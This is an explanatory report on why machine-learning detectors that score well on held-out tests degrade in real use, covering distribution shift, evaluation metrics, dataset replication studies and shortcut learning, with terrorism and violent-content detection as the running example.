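# Why machine-learning models that pass laboratory tests fail in real-world use, with terrorism detection as the main case

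## How a detector is trained, tested and scored

A machine-learning detector is a program that sorts cases into two classes, the ones somebody is looking for and all the rest, using a rule that an algorithm derived from examples. Hospitals use detectors to find tumours in scans, and banks use them to find fraud. Police forces, intelligence services and internet companies use them against terrorism, or would like to. Developers test a detector before deployment, which means use on real cases, and the scores they publish are often very high. The same detector can do much worse once it is deployed.

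### Learning from labelled examples

Training starts with examples that already have answers, called labels. For a detector of extremist posts, people usually read each post and label it "extremist" or "harmless". Software turns each post into a list of numbers that record its words and their order. The model is a formula that uses adjustable weights, from a few dozen to many billions of them, to turn those numbers into a single score.

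At first the weights are arbitrary, and so are the scores. The training algorithm compares each score with the label, computes a penalty (the "loss") that grows with the size of the mistake, and shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. After many rounds, most of the extremist posts in the collection score high and most of the harmless ones score low. Nobody gives the algorithm a definition of extremism, so the model can come to rely on any pattern in the numbers that lowers the loss.

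Success on the training examples proves little, because a model can succeed by memorising them. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares two students preparing for an exam. The first memorises the answers to every past paper, while the second has a poor memory but picks up patterns. If the exam reuses old questions, the first scores 100% and the second 90%. If the questions are new, the first may be unable to answer any, while the second may well still score 90%. Large neural networks have enough weights to memorise their training examples, even when the labels were assigned at random. In practice they often do well on new cases anyway, but their training error cannot show whether they will.

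### The held-out test

Developers therefore set part of the collection aside before training begins. Once the detector is finished, they run it on these withheld cases and count the mistakes. This is the held-out test. Write $f$ for the finished detector, $x_i$ for the $i$-th withheld case, $y_i$ for its label, and $\ell$ for a function that equals 1 when the detector errs and 0 when it does not. The test error over $n$ cases is then

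$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

A buyer wants to know the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the share of mistakes the detector would make on an endless stream of new cases from the same source. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has all those cases. But the test error, which is an average over a sample, estimates it much as an opinion poll estimates a vote.

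The estimate is good only under certain conditions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three that are together sufficient: the withheld cases were not used in any way to build the model, they are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them.

*Generalization in Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, calculates how many test cases a developer needs to be 95% confident that the test error is within one percentage point of the expected error. The answer is about 10,000 in the worst case, or about 15,000 by a stricter calculation that does not rely on large-sample approximations. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

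It is hard to keep test cases from influencing how a model is built. A developer who tries twenty detectors on one test set and reports the best has selected partly for luck. A developer who redesigns a detector after seeing its test result has used information from the test in the design. To avoid both problems, developers usually compare and tune detectors on a third portion of the data, called the validation set, and use the test set only at the end. Dive into Deep Learning acknowledges that, in practice, researchers seldom discard a test set after one use.

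The remaining condition, about the distribution, matters most for everything that follows. A distribution is the full range of possible cases together with how often each kind occurs. Statisticians call draws "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d., when every case comes from the same distribution and no case carries information about another. A collection that contains three hundred copies of one propaganda video breaks the independence part, because the copies are closer to one case than to three hundred. A random split will put copies in both the training and test sets, so a detector can score well on the test copies by memorising the training ones. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains the identical part as a requirement that the thing modelled be "sufficiently stable and unchanging through time".

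*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition as $P^{tr}(X,Y) = P^{te}(X,Y)$, meaning that the joint probability of inputs and labels is the same in training as in testing. For this to hold, both the mix of inputs and the relation between an input and its label must stay the same. A distribution shift occurs when deployment data break this condition.

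When developers shuffle one collection and split it at random, the training and test sets come from the same distribution, whatever the collection contains. The detector is therefore tested on the kind of cases it trained on. Posts from next year or from another country may come from a different distribution. The held-out test is a good measure of how the detector will do on similar cases, but it gives no evidence about whether the cases in deployment will be similar. According to Dive into Deep Learning, developers can't infer anything about performance on new data without the i.i.d. assumption or some other assumption in its place.

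Medical statisticians have separate terms for the two situations. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses "internal validation" for a test on data from the population that supplied the training data, which includes the held-out test. It uses "external validation" for a test on people from a different place, period or setting where doctors might use the model.

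### One detector, 1,000 posts

Suppose a company has trained a detector of extremist posts and held back 1,000 posts to test it, half of them extremist. The detector gives each post a score between 0 and 1 and flags every post that reaches a threshold the company has set. The numbers are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Harmless | 10 | 490 | 500 |
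| Total | 485 | 515 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists often call "recall", is the share of true targets that the detector flags, here 475 of 500, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 10 of 500, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true targets, here 475 of 485, or 98%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are true targets, here 500 of 1,000, or 50%. The base rate depends only on the test set, so it would be the same for any detector.

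The product looks excellent on all of these measures, but its precision depends on the mix of posts in the test. If the company added ten thousand more harmless posts of the same kind, precision would fall, because it is calculated from the "flagged" column, which combines both rows of the table. Sensitivity uses only the first row and the false-positive rate only the second, so neither would change. The company made half the test posts extremist because a balanced test is convenient, but no real platform has that proportion. The report later repeats the example at a realistic base rate, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate but a very different precision.

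Even for posts like those in the test, the 2% false-positive rate is uncertain because it was measured on only 500 harmless posts. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is a little over one percentage point either way. The true rate could be 1% or 3%, which would mean 10,000 or 30,000 false alarms for every million harmless posts.

The company could have chosen a different threshold. Suppose that a lower one catches 490 of the extremist posts and wrongly flags 60 harmless ones. Sensitivity rises to 98%, the false-positive rate rises to 12%, and precision falls to 89%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, which test data cannot determine. Van Calster and colleagues show that a threshold implies how many false alarms are acceptable for each correct detection. If a model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour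 is malignant, surgeons who operate aggressively at 10% or above accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. The same reasoning would apply to an agency deciding how many innocent people to investigate for each real suspect, provided that its detector is calibrated. This means that its scores behave like probabilities, so that about one in ten of the people who score 0.1 is a true target. A detector can rank cases well without being calibrated.

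Researchers use summary measures to compare detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold. The most common is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. It is 0.5 for a detector that scores cases at random and 1 for a detector that scores every target above every harmless case.

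In the example, the 500 extremist and 500 harmless posts form 250,000 pairs, each with one post of either kind. In 232,750 pairs, the extremist post is above the threshold and the harmless one below it, so the detector ranks them correctly. In 250 pairs, the order is reversed. In the remaining 17,000, both posts are on the same side of the threshold, and the table does not show which scored higher. The AUROC, which is the share of pairs ranked correctly, is therefore between 0.931 and 0.999, and two detectors with the same table could differ by as much as 0.068.

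The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity. It depends on the base rate because precision does. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a detector that scores at random gets an AUPRC equal to the base rate. This is 0.5 in the balanced test and 0.001 when one post in a thousand is extremist, so an AUPRC of 0.3 is worse than chance in the first setting and far better than chance in the second.

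Researchers disagree about whether to report AUROC or AUPRC when targets are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier favour the precision-based plot because it shows how many of the flagged cases are real. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule that AUPRC is better for rare targets. They prove that AUROC counts every false positive equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to those near the top of the ranking. By that analysis, an agency that can check only its hundred highest-scoring names has a reason to care about AUPRC, but an agency that is far more worried about misses than false alarms has a reason not to, however rare the targets are. Van Calster and colleagues defend AUROC as a measure of ranking but add that no AUROC, however high, is enough to make a model useful. In practice, neither measure can replace the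 error rates at the threshold that people will use.

### Four tasks under one name

"Terrorism detection" covers at least four tasks, and they share the machinery above and not much else.

One task is finding dangerous people. The input is a record of what people do, such as their calls, journeys and payments, and the labels come from a list of people the authorities already believe are involved in terrorism. McKendrick (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, describes SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program revealed by leaked documents. Its input was reportedly the phone metadata of 55 million people in Pakistan. A small group of known terrorist couriers were labelled positive, and everyone else negative. The typical error is flagging an innocent person whose habits resemble a courier's.

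In the example of the 1,000 posts, the detector's task is to find extremist content. The input is a text, image or video, and the label is a reader's judgment of whether it breaks a rule against extremist material. A typical error is to flag a news report, or a post that quotes propaganda to condemn it, because the words are largely the same as in the propaganda itself. Some technology companies combine such software with human experts, according to McKendrick, so a person may catch the mistake.

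The third task is to recognise weapons or faces in camera images. A weapon detector is given a frame of video, and the label is a box that an annotator drew around each gun or knife. The detector sometimes mistakes a phone or an umbrella for a gun, or misses a real gun that is small and half covered. Face recognition compares two images, one from the camera and one from a watchlist. The label is whether both show the same person, the score measures how similar they are, and the typical error is a false match. McKendrick mentions a case in which Amazon's Rekognition software matched members of the US Congress to other people's arrest photographs.

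The last task is to forecast where attacks will happen. A case is now a place and a period, such as one district in one month. The input is the record of earlier attacks there and nearby, often with political conditions or news reports added, and the label is whether an attack took place. Such a model is liable to keep flagging districts with a violent past and to miss the first attack in a quiet one. Some models exploit what McKendrick calls the "aftershock effect", the raised chance of another attack soon after the last. This effect helps the forecast, but it also means that cases are not independent, as the held-out test assumes, because one month's outcome carries information about the next. If developers shuffle the months before splitting them, the training data will contain the aftermath of attacks in the test set. They have to train on earlier months and test on later ones. They also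 have to rely on stationarity, a weaker assumption that Freiesleben and Zezulka mention for this kind of data, which holds that the statistical properties of the process behind the events stay the same over time.

For all four tasks, a detector's error rates in testing will carry over to real-world use if future cases resemble the collection, if the label means what its name suggests, and if the people under observation go on behaving as they did. Its precision will carry over only if targets are also as common as they were in the test. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) refers to "a slew of reasons" why results transfer badly from benchmarks to the world.

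## When the data in use differ from the training data

A held-out test cannot reveal a distribution shift. Measuring how a shift affects a detector requires testing the detector on data from elsewhere. Researchers have done this many times, mostly with images. Scores usually fall by anywhere from a point or two to more than thirty, and the size of the drop depends a good deal on what has changed.

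### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y|x) = p(y)\,p(x|y).$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) sets out the usual definitions in the context of self-driving vehicles and robots. In each definition, one factor changes and another stays the same.

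In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (or covariates), $p(x)$, changes, but $p(y|x)$, the probability of each output given an input, does not. Suppose a company trains a face-recognition system on well-lit frontal photographs and the police run it on a station camera at night. The mix of images has changed, but the lighting doesn't affect whether two images show the same person. Hodge and colleagues list other causes, including a blurred camera, more fog than the designers allowed for, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain.

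It may seem odd that a detector should fail when the right answers have not changed. The reason is that a model only approximates the right answers, and it approximates them best where it had plenty of examples. Write $e_f(x)$ for the chance that detector $f$ errs on input $x$. The expected error is then an average weighted by how common each input is:

$$R(f) = \sum_x p(x)\, e_f(x).$$

Suppose the face-recognition system makes errors on 2% of daylight images and 20% of night images (invented figures). Its error rate is 2.9% in a laboratory collection with 5% night images, but the same system has an error rate of 11% at a station where half the images are taken at night. If the laboratory had published the two rates separately, the police could have predicted the 11%, but a laboratory can't measure error rates for conditions it never photographed.

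In a label shift, targets become rarer or more common, but each class looks the same as before ($p(y)$ changes and $p(x|y)$ does not). Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, labelled roughly 10,000 posts from each of three platforms. They found violent threats in 1.56% of posts on Parler, a right-wing microblogging site, but in 0.12% of posts on Reddit, which removes such material. If threats read alike on both sites, and harmless posts did too, moving a detector from Parler to Reddit would involve a pure label shift, and targets would be a thirteenth as common. The detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate would stay the same, but its precision would drop.

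In a concept shift, $p(y|x)$ changes, so the same input now has a different right answer. If a government bans an organisation, a post praising it can become illegal overnight. A detector that reproduced the old labels perfectly would now be wrong about every such post. Concept shift is also the hardest kind of shift to notice. A platform can spot a covariate shift by comparing new inputs with old ones, but if $p(x)$ has stayed the same, it can't detect a concept shift until somebody labels new cases.

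Researchers define concept shift differently. For Hodge and colleagues, the inputs stay the same in a concept shift. Tamang and colleagues count any change in $p(y|x)$, whether or not the inputs change, and include the arrival of a class that was missing from training, such as a fox shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs. Their definition generally covers label shift too, because a change in how common targets are also changes the probability that a given post is a target. Real deployments tend to combine several kinds of shift. For example, Parler and Reddit differ in how people write and in how often they threaten each other.

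### What theory can promise

Theorists have tried to bound the damage in advance. In the simplest results, as Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, summarise them, the change in accuracy can be no larger than some distance between the old distribution and the new one. A better-known version is the bound of Ben-David and colleagues (2010). For a two-class detector $f$ from a family $\mathcal{H}$ of possible detectors, it is

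$$R_{te}(f) \le R_{tr}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P^{tr}, P^{te}) + \lambda.$$

The left-hand side is the error in the new domain, which is what a buyer wants to know. The first term on the right is the error in the old domain, which the held-out test estimates.

The second term measures how much the new inputs differ from the old ones, based on how often detectors in this family disagree with each other. Any two detectors have one rate of disagreement on the old inputs and another on the new inputs. The second term is the largest gap between those two rates across all possible pairs. A change in the inputs that does not change any pair's rate of disagreement adds nothing to the term.

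The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single detector in the family achieves over both domains. It is small if one detector works in both domains, but it may be large after a concept shift, because a detector that fits the old labels will not fit the new ones.

To prove the bound, let $g$ be the detector that achieves $\lambda$. In the new domain, $f$ can err only where $g$ errs or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most their rate in the old domain plus the second term. In the old domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and the second term gives the bound.

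Suppose a detector has a held-out error of 3%, the second term is 25 percentage points and $\lambda$ is 4 points. The bound then guarantees an error of at most 32% in the new domain. This guarantee is weak, and a buyer needs all three terms to calculate it. Estimating the second term requires a sample of inputs from the new domain, and estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled cases from it. An agency that wants to detect supporters of a group it has never encountered has neither. It knows only the held-out error, and the other two terms may well add up to more than 100%. Tamang and colleagues call this situation, in which the new distribution is entirely unknown, domain generalization.

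### Rebuilding a famous test

A experiment on image classifiers shows that even a small change in the data can matter. By 2019, researchers had compared classifiers on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each collection, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they searched the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, for images from a similar period, gave paid annotators nearly the same instructions, and collected 10,000 new images. They then ran existing models on the new test sets.

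Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's error on the old test set $S$ and the new one $S'$ into three parts, where $D$ and $D'$ are the distributions behind the two sets:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

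The last part, sampling luck, accounts for about one point at most with 10,000 images. The first part is the effect of reusing a test set, which researchers had done with the old images for years. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. If reuse were the main cause, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have gained little on the new images. This check would miss an effect that lowered every model's accuracy equally, as Recht and colleagues concede. Still, most of the drop seems to come from the middle part, a difference between two distributions that they had tried hard to make identical.

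Recht and colleagues could say roughly where the difference came from. At least ten annotators looked at each candidate image and said whether it showed the named object. The share who said yes is the image's selection frequency. Recht and colleagues assembled three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool, all correctly labelled, using different rules about this frequency. The choice of rule, a detail of data cleaning that few buyers would think to ask about, moved average accuracy by about 14 points. Compared with the original test, accuracy was 11.8 points lower in the version that tried to match the original frequencies, 3.2 points lower in the version that took images with frequencies above 0.7, and 2.1 points higher in the version that took the most agreed-upon images.

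A later correction, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), showed that matching images on a noisy measurement makes the new set harder than intended. The paper compares this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping the few that come up heads every time. Those coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but they are still fair. In the same way, some ambiguous Flickr images scored well with their ten annotators by chance and went into the new test as matches for clearer originals.

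In a simplified model of the process, Engstrom and colleagues find that the new set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the raw Flickr pool. With $n$ annotators per image, the pool's share is $(\alpha+\beta)/(n+\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the spread of frequencies in the pool. If both are 2, the pool makes up 29% of the mixture with ten annotators and 9% with forty. When they showed the real images to forty annotators each, the average frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the replacements. Their correction left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

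So the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appeared that models fail on a faithful new sample. But the correction offers little reassurance about deployment, because a police force that installs cameras isn't even trying to match the training data. Careful researchers who wanted the same distribution accidentally got a harder one without noticing, and the models lost more than ten points on it.

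### Shifts from real applications

The new ImageNet images at least came from the same website. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets in which the shift is one that users would meet in practice, such as a new hospital or a later year. They trained standard models on each. Some of the results were:

| Task | What changed | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
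| Tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years; worst region counts | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Wheat heads in field photographs | Other places and times | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group instead of average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Completing program code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

In the comments row, the training data included every demographic group, but some appeared only rarely. Accuracy averaged 92.2% but was 56.0% for the group the model handled worst. Shifts can also compound. In the satellite data, the gap between regions appeared only when the test images came from later years than the training images.

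These figures show how much a realistic shift can reduce performance, but not how often shifts cause large drops, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell. They left out other shifts they tried, including several between product categories, years and users in Amazon and Yelp reviews that made only a modest difference.

It is also hard to measure a drop fairly. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded wheat heads are hard for any model to pick out. A model trained in Europe and tested in North America might score low because the North American images are unfamiliar or because they are difficult. To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues keep the test images fixed and change the training data. The wheat figure of 63.3% comes from a model trained partly on images from the new places, so the loss of 13.7 points reflects unfamiliarity. The hospital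 figures come from two different sets of slides, so part of that gap could be due to difficulty. The same problem arises in comparing a laboratory test of face recognition with a trial in a public place, because people who look away from the camera are harder for any system to recognise, even one trained in that place.

Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict whether pedestrians stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. The data covered 506,283 stops between 2009 and 2012, of which 3.5% turned up a weapon. The inputs were things an officer could observe before making the stop. They trained the model on the first two years, tested it on the last two, and set a single threshold that found 60% of the weapons. Precision, the share of flagged pedestrians who had a weapon, was 36% for White pedestrians, 18% for Hispanic pedestrians and 13.5% for Black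 pedestrians.

This looks like a distribution shift, with a model that learned from one group and failed on another. If so, training on the right group should help. Koh and colleagues trained a model on Black pedestrians alone, and its precision for them was 13.1%. They did the same for the Bronx, where precision went from 7.5% to 7.4%. Besides, Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops, so the model had no shortage of examples. Koh and colleagues think the records were noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing. Part of the explanation may be simpler. Black people whom the police stopped on this suspicion were five times less likely than White people to have a weapon, and precision falls with the base rate even when a detector's error rates are equal across groups. Either way, collecting more local data of the same kind would not have fixed the model.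 (Koh and colleagues add that they oppose the stops, with or without machine learning.)

### When rankings survive the fall

There is good evidence on the other side. When Recht and colleagues ranked their models by accuracy on the old images and again on the new ones, the order hardly changed. For ImageNet, they could predict a model's new score from its old one with a straight line:

$$\text{acc}_{new} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{orig} - 20.2\%.$$

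A model with 80% on the original test should get about 69% on the new one.

Miller and colleagues tested how far this regularity extends by training more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on a held-out test against its accuracy after a shift. On several shifts the points fell almost exactly on a line, which accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet and 98.4% on the WILDS satellite images. Changing a model's settings, training it longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it only along the line.

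The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which stretches accuracies near 0 and 1 using the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. Recht and colleagues offer a toy model of why. Suppose every image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and model $j$ has a skill $s_j$. If it classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$, its accuracy on the whole test set satisfies

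$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_j) = \frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}.$$

A second test set has its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but each model's skill $s_j$ stays the same. Both probit-scaled accuracies are linear in $s_j$, so each is a linear function of the other. A harder test set lowers every model's score but does not change the ranking. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it is the true explanation. It shows that the regularity requires one kind of skill to decide success in both settings.

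Where that holds, a held-out test is a sound way to choose between two detectors, even though it overstates how well the chosen one will perform. Estimating its performance in the new setting requires locating the line, which takes labelled cases from that setting.

Accuracy on familiar data doesn't always predict accuracy on new data. On the tumour slides from WILDS, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new one. A buyer choosing by held-out accuracy could not have told them apart. The spread remained when each model's results were averaged over ten training runs.

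The line also fit poorly when Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, accounting for only 44% of the variation even though such noise is a very simple shift. When they gave the noise the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images, the figure rose to 93%. This agrees with their theoretical model, in which the relationship is linear if the shift only rescales the variation in the data, but may not be if the shift changes the variation's shape. They add that the relationship can become highly non-linear when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, which is a clear concern in counterterrorism.

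In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe conditions under which the correlation even turns negative, so that the model with the better held-out score does worse after the shift. Noisy data combined with "nuisance" features, which have no real bearing on the label, can be enough. Intuitively, a model that fits wrongly labelled cases must use something to tell them apart, and it can use irrelevant details. Shortcuts can have a similar effect. Sanyal and colleagues prove their bound for a linear model, so it shows that this reversal is possible but not how often it happens. But a list of suspected terrorists that contains mistakes, joined to thousands of facts about each person's phone use, fits the description well, so a better laboratory score is not a safe basis for choosing a detector of dangerous people.

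### Whether large pretrained models escape the problem

Most of these experiments used models trained on one dataset. Many developers now start with a foundation model, a very large network trained on large amounts of varied data, and adapt it to their task. Such a model might cope better with a shift because it has learned something more general, or just because it has seen more kinds of data and fewer things are new to it. If the second explanation is right, a foundation model may be less help in detecting rare and secretive behaviour, which may be missing from the varied data too.

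Miller and colleagues tested an early form of this idea by adapting models pretrained on ImageNet to other tasks. The pretrained models scored higher both before and after the shift. On the satellite images and one rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, however, they lost about as much accuracy as models without pretraining would lose from the same held-out accuracy. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, pretraining did change the relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy after the shift. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet contains many camera angles missing from the wildlife training set, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead, so there is no such variation to learn. If they are right, pretraining helps with a shift when the extra data cover it.

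They also ran ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 without adaptation. Nothing in these models' training favoured the old CIFAR-10 test over the new one, and their scores on the two tests were closer than those of models trained on CIFAR-10, but they still scored lower on the new test. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on one particular dataset, and part from the new images being harder for current methods.

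Newer models still have this problem. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested OpenVLA, a pretrained model with seven billion parameters that steers a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. The version tested had already been adapted to a set of simulated household-style tasks. In 100 attempts at five of those tasks, it succeeded 57 times. When a black rectangle covered part of the camera image and nothing else changed, it succeeded 17 times.

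That is a clean covariate shift and a large drop, but the study is small and all its runs share one random seed. Mahato and Ren also report no failures in 100 attempts with altered colours, which is hard to reconcile with 43 failures on unaltered images and is a reason for caution about the exact numbers. They did not test a comparable model without pretraining, so the result shows that a large pretrained model can still be brittle, but not whether pretraining made it less so. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) still treats distribution shift as one of nine main areas of concern for such models. A vendor who argues that a detector will work in a new setting because it is built on a foundation model should still test it there for the buyer, as any other vendor should.

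### Violent posts on different platforms

The study by Chen and colleagues, which supplied the figures for Parler and Reddit, is one of the few to train a detector of violent content on one collection and test it on another. Its own collection has 30,000 posts from Parler, Reddit and incels.is, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Three people read each post and, by majority vote, judged 243 posts (0.81%) violent. The other collection, which is older, has 28,643 sentences from YouTube comments, of which 1,387 (4.8%) contain threats or sympathy with violence.

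The two collections differ in all the ways described above. People write differently on YouTube, violence is about six times as common there, and the labelling rules conflict. Chen and colleagues label a post harmless if it only reports a mosque shooting, and they note that such posts are labelled differently in the YouTube collection.

With so few violent posts, Chen and colleagues made balanced test sets. They kept all the violent cases and added an equal number of harmless ones at random, which left 484 posts in their own set and 2,774 sentences in the YouTube set. They then trained a simple classifier that counts words. Its accuracy was:

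| Trained on | Tested on their own posts | Tested on YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Their own posts | 73.6% | 72.3% |
| YouTube | 68.0% | 82.2% |

As with the wheat fields, the fairer comparison is between detectors tested on the same data, which means reading down a column of the table. On YouTube, the detector trained on the new collection does 9.9 points worse than the one trained on YouTube. On the new collection, the YouTube detector does 5.6 points worse than the one trained there. Reading across the first row probably understates the problem, because the detector trained on the new collection loses only 1.3 points when it moves to YouTube, where comments seem to be easier to classify. Some of the 9.9-point gap may come from the size of the training set, since the YouTube detector learned from almost six times as many examples. The 5.6-point gap is also rough, given a margin of about four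 points either way on the smaller set.

Chen and colleagues conclude that threats share enough vocabulary for smaller platforms to use other people's data, perhaps with a little of their own added. The results support this to a point, since the imported detectors were clearly better than chance, which would be 50%. But the "local" score for the new collection comes from shuffling posts from all three platforms together, so it doesn't show how well a detector trained only on Parler posts would work on Reddit posts. The collection has only 12 violent posts from Reddit, too few to measure this well. Parler also supplied 158 of the 243 violent posts but only a third of the collection, so a classifier could improve its score somewhat just by recognising how people write on Parler.

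The balanced tests leave out the label shift. Half of their cases are violent, compared with fewer than one in a hundred on the platforms. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the balance to see whether violent posts are detectable at all. An accuracy of 68% on such a test means the miss rate and the false-positive rate average 32%. The researchers' classifiers also tended to miss the same sorts of post, including threats in coded language, threats in long and otherwise peaceful posts, and political threats that allude to history, such as a mention of guillotines.

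## Cues that predict the label only in the training data

A classifier that finds violent posts partly by recognising how people write on Parler is using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment. Shortcuts are especially misleading because they raise the laboratory score, which gives developers less reason to expect problems in deployment.

### How a shortcut forms

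Suppose a company wants to detect extremist videos. It takes most of its extremist examples from a research archive that stamps a logo on every video, and most of its harmless examples from ordinary users. Threatening speech also helps to tell the two classes apart. These are invented counts for 1,000 training videos:

| | Extremist | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Logo and threatening speech | 380 | 5 |
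| Logo only | 95 | 20 |
| Threatening speech only | 20 | 95 |
| Neither | 5 | 380 |

A detector that uses only the logo classifies 950 of the videos correctly, and one that uses only threatening speech classifies 800 correctly. Relying on the logo lowers the loss most, so the detector learns to rely mainly on it. A detector that weighs both cues perfectly still makes the same decisions as one that uses only the logo, because most videos are extremist in both rows with a logo and most are not in both rows without one.

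The company then runs the detector on 1,000 withheld videos from the same collection. The logo predicts the label equally well in those videos, so the detector scores 95%. A detector that used only speech would score 80%, and the company would reject it.

In deployment, people upload their videos directly and none has the logo. The detector has learned that videos without a logo are nearly always harmless, so it flags nothing. On 1,000 new videos, half of them extremist, it classifies the 500 harmless ones correctly and misses all 500 extremist ones. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, while the rejected detector would still score 80%.

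The logo is also easier for a real network to learn because it is always the same few pixels in the same corner, while threats take many forms. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors in three languages, cites earlier research for the principle that models learn the easiest rule that predicts the labels. In its own experiments, the easy cue was text length. The usual test on a random fifth of the same dataset cannot expose such a cue, as the paper points out, because the cue is equally present in the training and test portions.

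Some shortcuts exist because a person had already judged the case when the data was recorded. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a skin-cancer detector that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate detector for that dataset has to use the ink. But a detector meant to help doctors reach their judgment will be given photographs of skin that no one has marked yet.

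### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

Chest X-rays are the best-documented case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and never trained a pneumonia detector on Indiana's. The AUROCs were:

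| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test (bottom row). Most of its advantage over the single-hospital networks came from telling the hospitals apart rather than from having more training data, since within either hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone.

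Scoring the pooled test images by hospital alone, without using the X-rays themselves, gives an AUROC of about 0.86 for pneumonia. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the images without pneumonia. A rule that gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one therefore has a sensitivity of 0.92 and a false-positive rate of 0.20. The AUROC of a rule with only two scores is the average of its sensitivity and one minus its false-positive rate, which here is (0.92 + 0.80)/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

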